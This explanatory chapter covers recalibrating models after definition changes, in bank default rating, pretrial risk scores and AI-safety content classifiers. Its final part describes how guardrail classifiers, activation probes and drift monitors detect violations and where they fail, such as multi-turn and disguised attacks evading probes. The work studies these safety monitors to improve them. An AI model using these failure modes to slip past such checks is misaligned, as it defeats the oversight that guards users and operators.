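A model needs a record of defaults under the new rule, but a bank must wait a year to see whether a loan defaults within a year. Banks expected to wait about two years before they could rebuild their models entirely on real data. Until then, they had many years of reconstructed labels and a short period of real ones.

Analysts combined the two for the retail mortgages of the European bank mentioned above. They first built a logistic regression on about 15,000 records from both periods. This sample included every default but fewer than one in ten of the other loans, so its default rate was much too high. The prior-odds correction can fix this, but deciding what the correct average default rate should be was harder.

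They used Bayesian estimation, which starts from a prior distribution (a weighted range of plausible values) and revises it using new data. The prior came from the rebuilt history and had an average default rate of 1.75%. The real defaults gave a rate of 1.52%, and the combined estimate was 1.55%. The analysts then used a two-parameter logistic curve to adjust the model's probabilities to this average.

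The result is surprisingly close to the new data, given how much more history the bank had, because the prior was so wide that the history had almost no influence. The analysts gave the prior a standard deviation of 13.1 percentage points, which is the spread of individual outcomes when 1.75% of loans default (√(0.0175 × 0.9825) = 0.131). The uncertainty about an average over many thousands of loans is far smaller.

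The combined estimate depends on the prior's standard deviation. If it had been about 0.8 percentage points, roughly the year-to-year variation in the bank's default rate, the estimate would have been about 1.54%. If the analysts had treated all the historical loans as independent, the standard deviation would have been about 0.04 points and the estimate 1.74%. The first choice is more sensible, because loans in the same year share the same economy. But the real data are also thin, with a standard error of about 0.21 points, so chance alone could explain the gap between 1.75% and 1.52%.

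Combining rebuilt and real labels is still reasonable, as long as the weights reflect how much each source can be trusted. Banks also have an interest in the outcome. The analysts counted lower capital requirements among the method's benefits, and a lower default rate can lead to them. A validator should therefore ask for the estimate under several priors.

### Payment moratoria

A payment moratorium lets borrowers postpone payments for a time. Under the EBA guidelines, days past due aren't counted while the law suspends repayment, and instalments that a borrower postpones under a contractual right aren't late.

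Suppose a borrower is 60 days behind when a six-month moratorium begins on 1 April. The count of days past due stays at 60 until 1 October, so the borrower can't reach 90 days until the end of October, instead of the start of May. Someone who loses a job in April and stops paying can't reach 90 days until the end of December. Recorded defaults fall during the moratorium, even if more people are unable to pay. An analyst who mistook this fall for a change in the base rate would lower everyone's probability of default when the actual risk may be rising.

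The guidelines tell banks to keep looking, where possible, for other signs that a borrower is unlikely to pay. During a moratorium, more of the labels therefore depend on judgement and on how many customers a bank has time to assess, so a bank that makes few checks will record few defaults. A moratorium can also distort the model's inputs. The mortgage model described above uses past arrears and days past due, and a moratorium can stop both from growing, so the model may rate a borrower in trouble as low risk while the label also shows no default.

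A payment break can also create a default. When a bank grants one because a borrower is in financial difficulty, it has to compare the present value of the payments before and after the change:

fall in value = (old present value − new present value) / old present value.

Both values use the loan's original interest rate. At an annual rate of 5%, postponing every remaining payment by two months without charging extra interest lowers the value by 0.8%. A three-month delay lowers it by 1.2%, which is above the 1% limit, so the borrower is labelled positive. If the borrower pays interest at the original rate for the delay, the value doesn't fall. Two people with the same income and the same three-month break can therefore get different labels because only one is charged interest for the delay, although the bank must still check the one who pays interest for other signs of default.

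A bank that trains a model on data from a period with payment moratoriums should record when each borrower's moratorium began and ended. It can then extend the observation period for those borrowers or leave out the affected months. Leaving out the borrowers entirely would be riskier, because those who asked for a moratorium probably differ from those who didn't.

### Keeping the 1% limit

The EBA finished reviewing the guidelines in May 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA publishes official translation of amended guidelines* (2026) reports that the EBA judged the 1% limit still appropriate and made only targeted amendments.

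A higher limit would have had some appeal because fewer borrowers with mild difficulties would count as defaulted, and banks might be more willing to offer them help early. At 5%, a bank could postpone payments on the loan above for about a year without interest before the calculation alone triggered a default. But the change would have interrupted the series of consistent labels that banks had been collecting since 2021. They would have had to recalculate the value of past restructurings, relabel some of them, and check or recalibrate their models again. A revised definition has to be enough of an improvement to justify that work, and in 2026 banks had only recently paid to recalibrate their old models.

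The main technical amendment changes how banks treat late payments in non-recourse factoring, where a bank buys a company's unpaid invoices and can't reclaim the money from the company if its customers fail to pay. A bank can therefore limit its search for changed labels to that part of its business, and a bank that buys no such invoices has nothing to relabel because of this amendment.

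## Judging old scores after the rules change: pretrial risk tools

A bail reform can change how people behave as well as how courts treat them, whereas European regulators' new definition of default didn't change anyone's income. Many US courts adopted risk scores as part of a bail reform, so the reform that introduced the model may also have made its predictions out of date.

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the accused person goes home or waits for trial in jail. Under money bail, release often depends on paying a deposit, and people who can't afford it stay in jail. Reformers hoped judges would rely less on money if they had a statistical estimate of risk. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used tool funded by the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures, uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and record. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing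 a court date and one for a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for violence. Its developers analysed about 750,000 cases from some 300 jurisdictions.

Koepke and Robinson argue in *Danger Ahead* that pretrial risk tools make "zombie predictions". The training data describe people whom courts released under older practices, but courts now apply the scores to people who get text reminders, supervision and release without payment. If those measures work, the scores overestimate risk. New York City planned a tool based on data from 2009 to 2015, although its citywide supervised release programme began only in March 2016. In their March 2018 draft, Koepke and Robinson wrote that the old data "will" lead to systematic overestimates. In the published version they wrote "may", which fits the evidence better.

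### Reminders, flight and time in jail

Outcomes will probably improve somewhat after a reform. Koepke and Robinson cite an experiment in New York in which text reminders reduced missed court dates by 21% to 26%. They also cite research estimating that immediately releasing 40,000 people with the lowest bail in Harris County, Texas, would have prevented about 1,600 felonies and 2,400 misdemeanours, because time in jail makes later offending more likely. Old arrest records therefore partly reflect the effects of detention.

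If a reform changes only the base rate of missed court dates, the prior-odds correction can fix the probabilities. But "failure to appear" covers both people who forget a date and people who flee. Reminders mainly help the first group, so they can change the mix of cases under the label as well as the base rate.

Two hypothetical defendants each have a 20% chance of missing court. One has an 18% chance of forgetting and a 2% chance of fleeing, and the other has the reverse. Reminders that halve forgetting lower the first person's total to 11% and the second's to 19%. The label's definition hasn't changed, but the mix of reasons for missing court has, so no single correction is right for both people. If they had the same score before the reminders, they still do, although their risks now differ.

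### Outcomes only for people who were released

Courts can observe a defendant's pretrial behaviour only if they release that defendant. This is the problem of selective labels, in which earlier decisions determine which cases have an outcome. In *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness?*, Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023) compare this to lending, where a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it approves the loan.

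A hypothetical court has 1,000 people with the same high score. Half have stable homes and a 10% risk of a new arrest, and the others have a 30% risk. The judges know who has a stable home, but the score doesn't account for it. If the judges release only those with stable homes, the recorded arrest rate is 10%. If a reform releases everyone, the rate rises to 20%, although nobody has become more dangerous. If the reform also reduces each person's risk by a quarter, the rate is 15%, and the old estimate of 10% is still too low.

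Selective labels can therefore cause the opposite error from the one Koepke and Robinson expect. The direction of the error depends on how judges used to choose whom to release. Under money bail, release depends partly on wealth, so the effect is hard to predict.

### What happened in Kentucky

Kentucky began requiring courts to use a validated risk tool in 2011 and adopted the PSA in July 2013. In *The Public Safety Assessment*, DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues examined 164,597 cases booked from July 2013 to December 2014 in which the defendant was released, 68.5% of the total. The table compares their results with the rates in the PSA's development data, as Koepke and Robinson report them.

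| Score | New arrest, development data | New arrest, Kentucky | Missed court, development data | Missed court, Kentucky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.9% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 15% | 6.8% | 15% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 23% | 10.9% | 20% | 13.9% |
| 4 | 30% | 15.1% | 31% | 19.8% |
| 5 | 48% | 19.7% | 35% | 26.5% |
| 6 | 55% | 26.3% | 40% | 32.1% |

Kentucky's rates are lower at every score, but they rise in the same order. The AUROC was about 0.65 for both outcomes, so the tool ranked people only somewhat better than chance.

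A simple base-rate correction works well for missed court dates. Multiplying the development odds by 0.65 predicts every Kentucky rate to within three percentage points. For new arrests, a factor of 0.4 fits scores 1 to 4 closely but predicts 27% at score 5 and 33% at score 6, well above the actual rates. One possible reason is that judges kept the riskiest high scorers in jail. The new-arrest correction is least accurate for the people a court is most likely to consider detaining.

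The table shows that the development rates were too high for Kentucky, but not that a reform was the reason. Kentucky had banned commercial bail bonds in 1976 and already had statewide pretrial services. The development database also drew heavily on federal courts, whose defendants differ from those in state courts. Kentucky's own earlier rates are a better comparison. DeMichele and colleagues cite a validation from the summer of 2009, before the reform, in which 8% of released defendants missed court and 7% had a new arrest. In 2013 and 2014 the figures were 14.8% and 10.6%. The earlier study covered only three months and evaluated a different tool, but nothing in its data suggests that risk fell after the reform. A tool calibrated to the 2009 data would have underestimated both outcomes in 2013 and 2014.

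A later programme also provides some evidence against a general fall in risk. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied automatic release without bail for low-level arrests in Kentucky. The programme cut hours in detention by 43% and raised missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Some of the increase in missed dates may have occurred because people who are released have more opportunity to miss court than people in jail.

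Koepke and Robinson's example from Denver has a similar weakness. Developers of a Colorado tool projected that 49% of people in the highest-risk category would miss court, but only 20% did in 2013 and 23% in 2014. Colorado passed its bail reform in May 2013, but Denver had already placed 22% of defendants in that category in 2012, compared with a projected 8%. The category was probably taking in many lower-risk people before the reform began.

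### The same tool before and after an order

Cook County, which includes Chicago, offers a more direct test because it used the PSA before and after a reform. In September 2017 the chief judge told judges to presume release without money bail. Stemen and Olson, in *Dollars and Sense in Cook County*, compared 12,756 people who had a first felony bond hearing between November 2015 and April 2016 with 11,372 who had one in the same months two years later. They followed each person until the case ended or for twelve months, whichever came first. The results below cover only released defendants and adjust for charges, personal characteristics and PSA scores.

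| Outcome | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a court date | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| New criminal case | 17.5% | 17.1% |
| New case for an offence against a person | 3.0% | 3.1% |

Only the rise in missed court dates was statistically significant. The chief judge had also ordered a reminder system by December 2017, which might have been expected to reduce missed dates. Reminders may still have kept the rise smaller than it would otherwise have been.

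After the order, the share of defendants released rose only from 77% to 81%, but the share whom judges released without requiring payment rose from 26% to 57%. The comparison is therefore a reasonable test of replacing money bail, but a weak test of releasing many people whom the court used to detain.

The PSA's original rates were still far too high for Cook County. According to The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*, 24% of released people with the top new-crime score faced new charges between October 2017 and December 2018, compared with 55% in the development data. New cases were about as common before the order as after it, so the order probably doesn't explain much of this gap. Differences between the county and the places that supplied the development data are a more likely explanation.

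### How many flagged people were charged with violence

Figures for violence vary widely because places count different people and different events.

| Place | Who was counted, among people released | Outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA development data | Top violence score | Arrest for a violent crime | 7% |
| Kentucky, 2013–14 | Violence flag | Arrest for a violent crime | 3.0% |
| Cook County, 2017–18 | Violence flag | New violent charge | about 1% |
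| New Jersey, 2018 | Highest risk category | Arrest for a violent crime | 14% |
| Bernalillo County, New Mexico | Top risk score and violence flag | New violent felony charge | 7% |

In Kentucky, 325 violent arrests came from roughly 10,800 flagged cases, a rate of about 3%. The rate without a flag was 1.0%, so the flag identified a group at higher risk. Low precision is normal for such a rare outcome, but more than 80% of the violent arrests involved people without a flag. Kentucky's court training materials had included a claim that flagged people were 17 times as likely to commit violence. When The Appeal asked about the figure, a court spokesperson said it was a mistake.

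New Jersey's courts suggested that release rates might partly explain the differences. New Jersey released 96% of defendants, Cook County 84% and Kentucky 69%. Releasing more high-risk people would raise the observed rate, as in the hypothetical court above. But Cook County released a larger share than Kentucky and reported less violence, so other factors must matter too.

The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Chief Judge Evans releases bail reform report* announced that the court's own evaluation had found no added threat to public safety. Critics objected that the evaluation used a narrow definition of violence and didn't follow recently released people for long enough to see whether they reoffended. Stemen and Olson counted every new case whose main charge was an offence against a person, and found a rate of about 3% among all released defendants, three times the court's figure for flagged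 people alone. The definition of violence and the length of follow-up can therefore affect the measured rate more than whether people were flagged.

The small number of arrests adds to the uncertainty. *Protecting Pretrial Freedom* (2019), a campaign report by the Coalition to End Money Bond, reports 20 arrests for violence among 2,874 released people with the top new-crime score. That is 0.7%, compared with 0.5% for people with lower scores. The 95% range for the first figure is about 0.4% to 1.1%, so these data can't show whether the high scorers were more violent.

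### Whether the overestimates matter

A defender of the tools can reply that the scores may still rank people correctly by risk even when the predicted probabilities are wrong, and that ranking is enough for a county that offers a fixed number of supervision places to the people with the highest scores. The Kentucky results support this, at least for broad groups.

Detention is different because it depends on how high the risk is. Sandra Mayson, a law professor interviewed by The Appeal, argues that a risk too low to justify locking up someone who faces no charges is also too low to justify pretrial detention. A judge applying that standard might detain someone at a 55% risk and release someone at 24%. The effect is larger still if a court builds the scores into a fixed rule. Moore and colleagues studied more than 15,000 released felony defendants in Bernalillo County and found that 71% of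 those with the top score and a violence flag faced no new charge of any kind. A rule to detain everyone in that group would have jailed that 71% too, unless their lawyers persuaded a judge to release them.

A court could correct the probabilities through local revalidation, keeping the PSA's points but printing its own recent outcome rates beside each score. Matthew DeMichele recommends regular recalibration but told The Appeal that many jurisdictions lack the data. Arnold Ventures replied that the tool works consistently everywhere and that courts can consider local factors when they set release conditions. This reply addresses concerns about how the tool ranks defendants more than concerns about its probabilities.

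Judges without a risk score also learn from the past. A judge who spent ten years under money bail may expect too many missed court dates after reminders begin. Moore and colleagues point out that the press reports terrible crimes by released defendants but rarely covers people courts detained unnecessarily, so a judge's experience may exaggerate risk too. Koepke and Robinson accept that every prediction relies on old data, but object to using data from different places and periods without checking the results. The useful comparison is therefore between judges with a locally checked score and judges without one. The Kentucky and Cook County studies did not make this comparison.

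### What a new validation would have to measure

A court that wants to check its scores after a reform needs more than an AUROC. It should record:

1. The outcome rate at each score among people released since the reform, with the same follow-up period for everyone.
2. The share of people released at each score, and how long they spent in jail first.
3. Whether someone who missed court returned within days or disappeared, and which offences count as violent.
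4. Which reminders and supervision each person received.
5. Results by group. At Kentucky's lowest missed-court score, 11.4% of Black defendants and 6.7% of white defendants missed court, so one statewide rate would be wrong for both.

The court needs to know what share of people it releases at each score, because it can't observe whether the people it detains would have been arrested again. If it releases 70% of top scorers and 26% of those have a new arrest, the rate for all top scorers could be from 18% to 48%, depending on what the detained people would have done. A reform that releases more top scorers narrows this range. The court also needs large samples to estimate the rates of rare outcomes such as violence.

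Some courts have collected part of this evidence. New Mexico's court administration revalidated the PSA locally in a study published in 2021, and Moore and colleagues used its data. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* reports later court appearance rates for Kentucky of 79% overall and 63% for the group at highest risk of missing court, so 37% of that group missed a date. If the group is comparable to people with the top score in 2013 and 2014, the rate of missed dates rose from 32%. The PSA's original figure of 40% would then be nearly right, although it was eight points too high for the earlier data.

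The Cook County results were obtained under rules that no longer apply, because Illinois has since become the first state to end cash bail completely. A state office provides pretrial assessments in 75 of Illinois's 102 counties. Nine months into the new system, the office published its first data, which Lincoln Daily News' *After 9 months, state data begins to detail new pretrial detention* describes as early and incomplete. Nobody released under the new law had been out for a full year by then, so a twelve-month follow-up like Stemen and Olson's was not yet possible.

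## Moving a content or AI-safety classifier to a new policy

Online platforms and companies that run chatbots write their own label rules and can change them at any time. Many enforce the rules with a classifier that labels each post, image or chatbot reply as allowed or as a violation. Classifiers that check what goes into or comes out of an AI model are often called guardrails. A company that installs a ready-made guardrail also gets the developers' definition of a violation, which may differ from the company's own.

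### Harmful under which policy

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an image's acceptability as depending on the policy in force as well as the image. A medical education site may allow a picture of a naked body that a family site blocks, so switching from one site's policy to the other's is a label-rule change.

A new policy can change the base rate a lot. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people label 62 pairs of images under five policies. Each pair has an unsafe image and a copy in which an image editor has replaced the offending detail. The share of images that violate the policy ranges from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which forbids any picture of a kiss.

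In some tests, a model judges whether content is harmful without being given a policy. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) treats this as a separate task from detecting violations of written rules, because such tests measure whether the model can recover the line the benchmark's annotators drew between harmful and acceptable content. A good result is useful to a platform only if the platform's policy draws that line in roughly the same place.

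### Tests with too many violations

A test needs many violations to measure sensitivity, so test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of them than real traffic does. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives figures per 100,000 interactions for a hypothetical system that stops 90% of attacks, at different base rates and false-alarm rates.

| Share that are attacks | Harmless interactions interrupted | Attacks stopped | False alarms | Precision |
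|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |

On a test set where half the examples are attacks, the system in the first two rows would have 98.9% precision. If attacks become ten times rarer, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about a tenth of its earlier value to keep precision the same.

Test sets can also make a classifier look worse than it is. They often include harmless cases chosen to resemble violations, and a classifier will wrongly flag more of these than it would holiday photos and recipes. The false-alarm rate should therefore be measured on ordinary traffic.

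For the benchmark in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Gummadi, Weber and Dash (2026) hand-labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, including a random sample. On the random posts, general models that can read text and images reached an F1 of 0.60 when given the policy, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. F1 falls when positives are rare, so 0.60 looks poor beside scores on balanced tests. The comparison with Bluesky's system is fair because both were judged on the same posts.

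### Three ways to follow a new policy

| | Fixed-policy classifier | Model that reads the policy | Correction layer on a fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team changes | The model's weights, by retraining | The policy text or a set of examples | A small added model |
| Labels under the new policy | Many, for training | Few or none to start, some for testing | Some for fitting, more for testing |
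| Access to the model | Weights | Ordinary input and output | Internal activations |
| Main risk | It keeps following the old policy | It ignores or misreads the new one | It copies mistakes in the new labels |

Fixed-policy classifiers include WildGuard and Llama Guard 4. Some allow small adjustments. According to Piao and colleagues, users of Llama Guard can exempt a whole category of harm but must retrain the model to restructure the categories.

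Shieldstral (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) is a small model of the second kind, trained to answer a yes-or-no question about a piece of content, such as whether it promotes violence. The user writes the question, and the relative probability of "yes" and "no" gives a score. Training paired the same content with different questions, so the model could not succeed by learning one general idea of "unsafe".

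The team tested Shieldstral on categories they had drawn up separately from the training categories. A text about kidnapping, for example, should get the answer "no" when the question is about physical violence. Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is nearly seven times as large and writes out its reasoning before answering. Language models wrote the test texts, and each question covered one category, so the test is easier than applying a long policy with exceptions.

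A policy can also consist of past decisions. Gummadi and colleagues found that written rules and examples worked about equally well at their best. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a system that finds the most similar past cases and decides by a vote of their labels. When the policy changes, moderators update the labels in the case library without changing the model. Only cases in the disagreement set need new labels, but someone still has to find them.

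A new rule may have no known violations to train on. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) uses one model to describe the content in words and another to judge the description. Developers can then edit a harmless description so that it describes a violation of the new rule, and train the second model on such edits without any real violations. Invented violations may not resemble the ones users eventually post, so developers would still need real examples to measure sensitivity.

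### The same image under different policies

A model that accepts a written policy doesn't necessarily follow it. Song and colleagues built PolicyShiftBench to test this. It has 2,000 questions about 265 images. Each question comes with seven policies, one for each type of risk, such as violence, privacy or text in images. The correct answer is "block" if any of the seven forbids the image.

Three AI models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a weapon or a political slogan, and the majority answer was used. A computer then applied each policy to those facts. One policy for text in images forbids hate speech, profanity and sexual advertising, and a stricter one also forbids political messages, so a picture of a campaign slogan violates only the stricter policy. Human reviewers checked a sample of the data and found 95% of the items acceptable.

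The benchmark's main score measures how often a model changes its answer correctly when the policy changes. For each image and type of risk, Song and colleagues take every pair of policies that require different answers, and count a pair as correct only if the model answers correctly under both policies. They calculate the share of correct pairs for each combination of image and risk type, then average those shares.

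The flip score helps identify models whose F1 makes them look better than they are. About half of the questions have the answer "block", so a model that blocked everything would have an F1 of about 67% and a flip score of zero. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general model, had similar scores on one half of the benchmark, with an F1 of 65.9% and a flip score of 2.0. Tossing a coin for each question would give a flip score of about 25, since both answers in a pair have to be right.

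| Model | F1, familiar policies | F1, held-out policies | Flip score, familiar | Flip score, held-out | Flip score, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 29.2 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 48.4 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0 | 74.2 | 45.4 | 55.9 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8 | 67.0 | 73.8 | 70.4 | 72.1 |

"Familiar" here means familiar to PolicyShiftGuard, which Song and colleagues trained for the task. Llama Guard 4 did far worse than random guessing because it gave nearly the same answer whatever the policy was. Google, OpenAI and others have released stronger general models since the test, so a platform could now get better results from a general model than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did.

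PolicyShiftGuard learned from matched questions in which the image is the same but one policy blocks it and the other allows it. Training adds a penalty of

max(0, m − [score for blocking under the strict policy − score for blocking under the lenient policy]).

The penalty is zero only when the first score exceeds the second by at least the margin m. The 7B model's average F1 was 72.9 after an earlier stage of training. Further training on the matched questions raised it to 76.9 with the penalty but lowered it to 59.2 without the penalty.

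On the held-out policies, the 7B model's F1 fell by almost 20 points, while its flip score fell by only 3.4. Gemini 3 Flash had higher F1 and accuracy on these policies. Much of the 7B model's decline was in privacy, where its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 15.3%, compared with 92.0% for Gemini. The cause may be a privacy policy that reverses the usual rule by blocking every image that does not show an identity document or bank card. Models that hardly ever blocked anything got almost none of the held-out privacy questions right, so the correct answer to nearly all of them must have been "block". The flip score requires both a "block" and an "allow" answer for the same image, so it probably leaves out most of these questions, and a team that relied on it alone would have missed the model's worst failure.

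Piao and colleagues trained a general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, under only one of their five policies and tested it under all five. They report F1 scores, except under the most permissive policy, where nothing is a violation and they report accuracy.

| Training | Most permissive | Second | Third | Fourth | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| On the most permissive policy | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
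| On the strictest policy | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

Training on the most permissive policy produced a model that called everything safe, but this is an extreme case because every training label was "safe". The drops after training on the strictest policy were too small to call severe, as Piao and colleagues do. Compared with the untrained model, accuracy fell by 7 points under the most permissive policy and F1 fell by 1 point under the second, while scores under the other two policies improved slightly. Scores under the second policy were already low before training.

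Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its own attempts are correct, did less damage. After reinforcement learning on the most permissive policy, the model scored within about 5 points of the untrained model under every policy.

### Correcting a fixed classifier

A company may want to keep a classifier that it has already tested and correct only the verdicts that conflict with its own policy. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) does this with probes. A probe is a small classifier that makes predictions from a larger model's internal activations, the numbers the larger model computes while processing an input. Here the probe estimates the probability that the larger model's verdict is correct under the company's policy. If the estimate is below 50%, the system reverses the verdict.

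Training a probe on a safety classifier's activations can work because these classifiers are usually fine-tuned language models, and their activations may still contain information that the original policy didn't require. A probe can use that information to distinguish cases that received the same final score, which a correction based only on the score can't do.

The "regime" in the method's name refers to the classifier's verdict, not the conditions in which cases arise. Sandoval and Topcu train one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones. A wrong "safe" verdict is always a missed violation, and a wrong "unsafe" verdict always blocks something harmless. A shared linear probe has to use one weighted sum of the activations for both verdicts, though the signs of a missed threat may have little in common with those of a joke mistaken for a violation. Calibrating each verdict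 separately can stretch, shift or reverse that sum, but it doesn't change the weights.

Separate probes agreed with the policy more often than shared probes in all 60 comparisons, which covered three classifiers and two public datasets, with ten random splits of each dataset. With a single calibration for both verdicts, the average gain over a shared probe ranged from 0.8 to 5.3 points. Calibrating the separate probes individually made almost no further difference.

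The next table compares the original classifiers with the corrected ones.

| Dataset and classifier | Agreement with policy | Missed violations caught | Allowed items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 3 | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| WildGuardMix, Llama Guard 3 | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
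| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

Agreement rose in every row, but in half of them the corrected system also blocked more allowed items. That could outweigh the benefit where violations are rare. Suppose a company has 100,000 exchanges, of which 100 are violations, and the error rates in the third row apply. The correction would catch at most 81 more violations and wrongly block about 7,000 more exchanges. The company would first have to recalibrate the probes for its own base rate.

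An AI judge, GPT-5-Nano, supplied the reference labels by applying the written policy. It agreed with the datasets' human labels on 91.9% of items in PKU-SafeRLHF and 93.0% in WildGuardMix. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the corrected systems against the human labels instead, agreement rose in four of the six rows and fell in two. The larger fall was from 98.7% to 95.7%, for WildGuard on WildGuardMix. The probes learned to reproduce the judge's labels, so they moved the classifiers towards the judge's level of agreement with people, even where a classifier had started above it. WildGuard had an unusual advantage on WildGuardMix because it had been trained on part of that dataset. The human labels also don't necessarily follow the company's policy. Even so, a company that uses an AI judge should first have people check the judge's labels.

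The most direct test of a label-rule change used a clause that two of the classifiers had not been trained on. It prohibits a chatbot from agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the reply contains nothing harmful. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the rate at which Llama Guard 3 and Beaver caught violations was about 12 percentage points lower for this clause than for clauses they had been trained on. The correction reduced the gap to 1.8 points or less. On WildGuardMix, both classifiers improved, but a gap remained. WildGuard, which had been trained on a similar rule, caught 91% of these violations on PKU-SafeRLHF without the correction and did not improve with it. The result is encouraging for policies that add a related rule, but testing one clause can't show how the method would handle a very different one.

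The probes require access to the classifier's activations, so they can't be used with most models that companies rent over the internet. A version that used only the classifier's score caught far fewer of the violations that the classifier had missed, for example 22% instead of 70% for Llama Guard 3 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The classifier had tended to label these violations safe with high confidence.

### Monitoring and repair

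Sandoval and Topcu also use the probes to watch for changes in traffic. For "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts separately, the monitor counts how often the estimated probability that the verdict is correct falls below 50% and below 95%. It raises an alarm when low estimates stay more frequent than on normal traffic. An increase among "safe" verdicts suggests that violations are getting through, and an increase among "unsafe" verdicts suggests overblocking. A chart of the share of blocked items might not reveal missed violations, because they are counted as ordinary traffic.

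The monitor uses no new labels, so it cannot detect a change that affects only the policy. A company that rewrites its rules has to refit the probes on labels that follow the new rules.

To test the monitor, Sandoval and Topcu simulated new kinds of attack on Llama Guard 3. They left ten categories of harm out of the probes' training, then mixed one at a time into recorded traffic, raising its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically after about 7,300 items, when the new category's share had reached 11.5% and about 420 of its items had appeared. It also raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs without an attack. A standard test on the classifier's scores detected every attack too, slightly later but with no false alarms, so the monitor's advantage in detection is small.

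The probes allow a repair that takes less work than retraining the classifier. After an alarm, the company labels 300 recent items and uses them to refit and calibrate the probes. It then tests the result on another 300 labelled items. The repair passes if, compared with before the attack, sensitivity has fallen by no more than 5 points and the share of allowed items blocked has risen by no more than 5 points. If it fails, the company can label 300 more, up to four times, before retraining the classifier.

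Within this budget, 79 of the 100 repairs passed, 64 of them at the first attempt. The median repair used 600 labels, including the 300 for testing. When Sandoval and Topcu removed the cap and used all available data, 87 passed.

The repairs were less effective than these numbers suggest. Refitting raised sensitivity in only 44 of the 79 successful cases, left it unchanged in 27 and lowered it in 8, with a median gain of 1.4 points. In many cases the old probes were probably still good enough, and the labels confirmed it. The test was also coarse. One test sample had only 47 violations among its 300 items, so each missed violation lowered sensitivity by about 2 points, when the tolerance was 5 points.

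Sandoval and Topcu tried retraining the classifier on only one attack, for which no repair had passed. Retraining alone made it block too many allowed items in four of five attempts. Adding refitted probes solved this, and all five versions then passed on a larger test set. But the original classifier with refitted probes also passed on the larger set, so the experiment doesn't show that retraining was necessary.

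They also ran several attacks in succession. After each repair, the monitor counted the latest attack as normal traffic, and in two of the five sequences it eventually failed to detect a new one. By then, attacks made up 43% and 54% of the traffic it counted as normal. A company could avoid this by keeping a fixed sample of its original traffic for comparison. The simulation also didn't cover attacks that arrive suddenly, several at once, or in conversations with many turns, as real ones may.

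### Probes on unfamiliar traffic

Probes have often failed on data unlike their training data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate malicious requests from harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the same datasets, but ranged from 0% to 43% on malicious requests from two other datasets.

The probes seem to have learned how the requests were worded. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the familiar data. When the team replaced the harmful part of a request with something innocent and kept the sentence structure, the probes still flagged most of the rewritten requests. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as one about how to "kill" a computer process. Each probe was trained on one malicious and one harmless dataset, so it could use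 any difference in style to tell them apart.

Sandoval and Topcu checked whether their own probes had the same weakness. A version that used only word and character patterns caught between 7% and 56% of the missed violations, while the probes caught between 29% and 81%. This is good evidence that the activations contained information beyond those patterns. But both versions were trained and tested on the same dataset, so the result doesn't show that the probes would do well on an entirely different one.

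Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google's experience with probes that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. A simple probe trained on short prompts missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks in very long prompts. A redesigned probe, also trained only on short prompts, missed just 3% of the long ones. Training an existing design on long prompts also worked, but raised the training cost 22-fold. The redesigned probe still missed about a quarter of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and deliberately disguised requests were hard to detect with any method in the study.

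Combining a probe with a language model gave the best results, with fewer errors by the study's weighted measure than either gave alone. The probe classified the clear cases, and only the uncertain ones, fewer than a tenth of the total, went to the language model.

Google's team also allowed for the rarity of attacks when setting the threshold, by giving the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. By the expected-cost formula, if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, this would amount to treating a missed attack as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in 100 were an attack, the ratio would be only about 10, so a team that copies these weights should check that the implied costs suit its own traffic.

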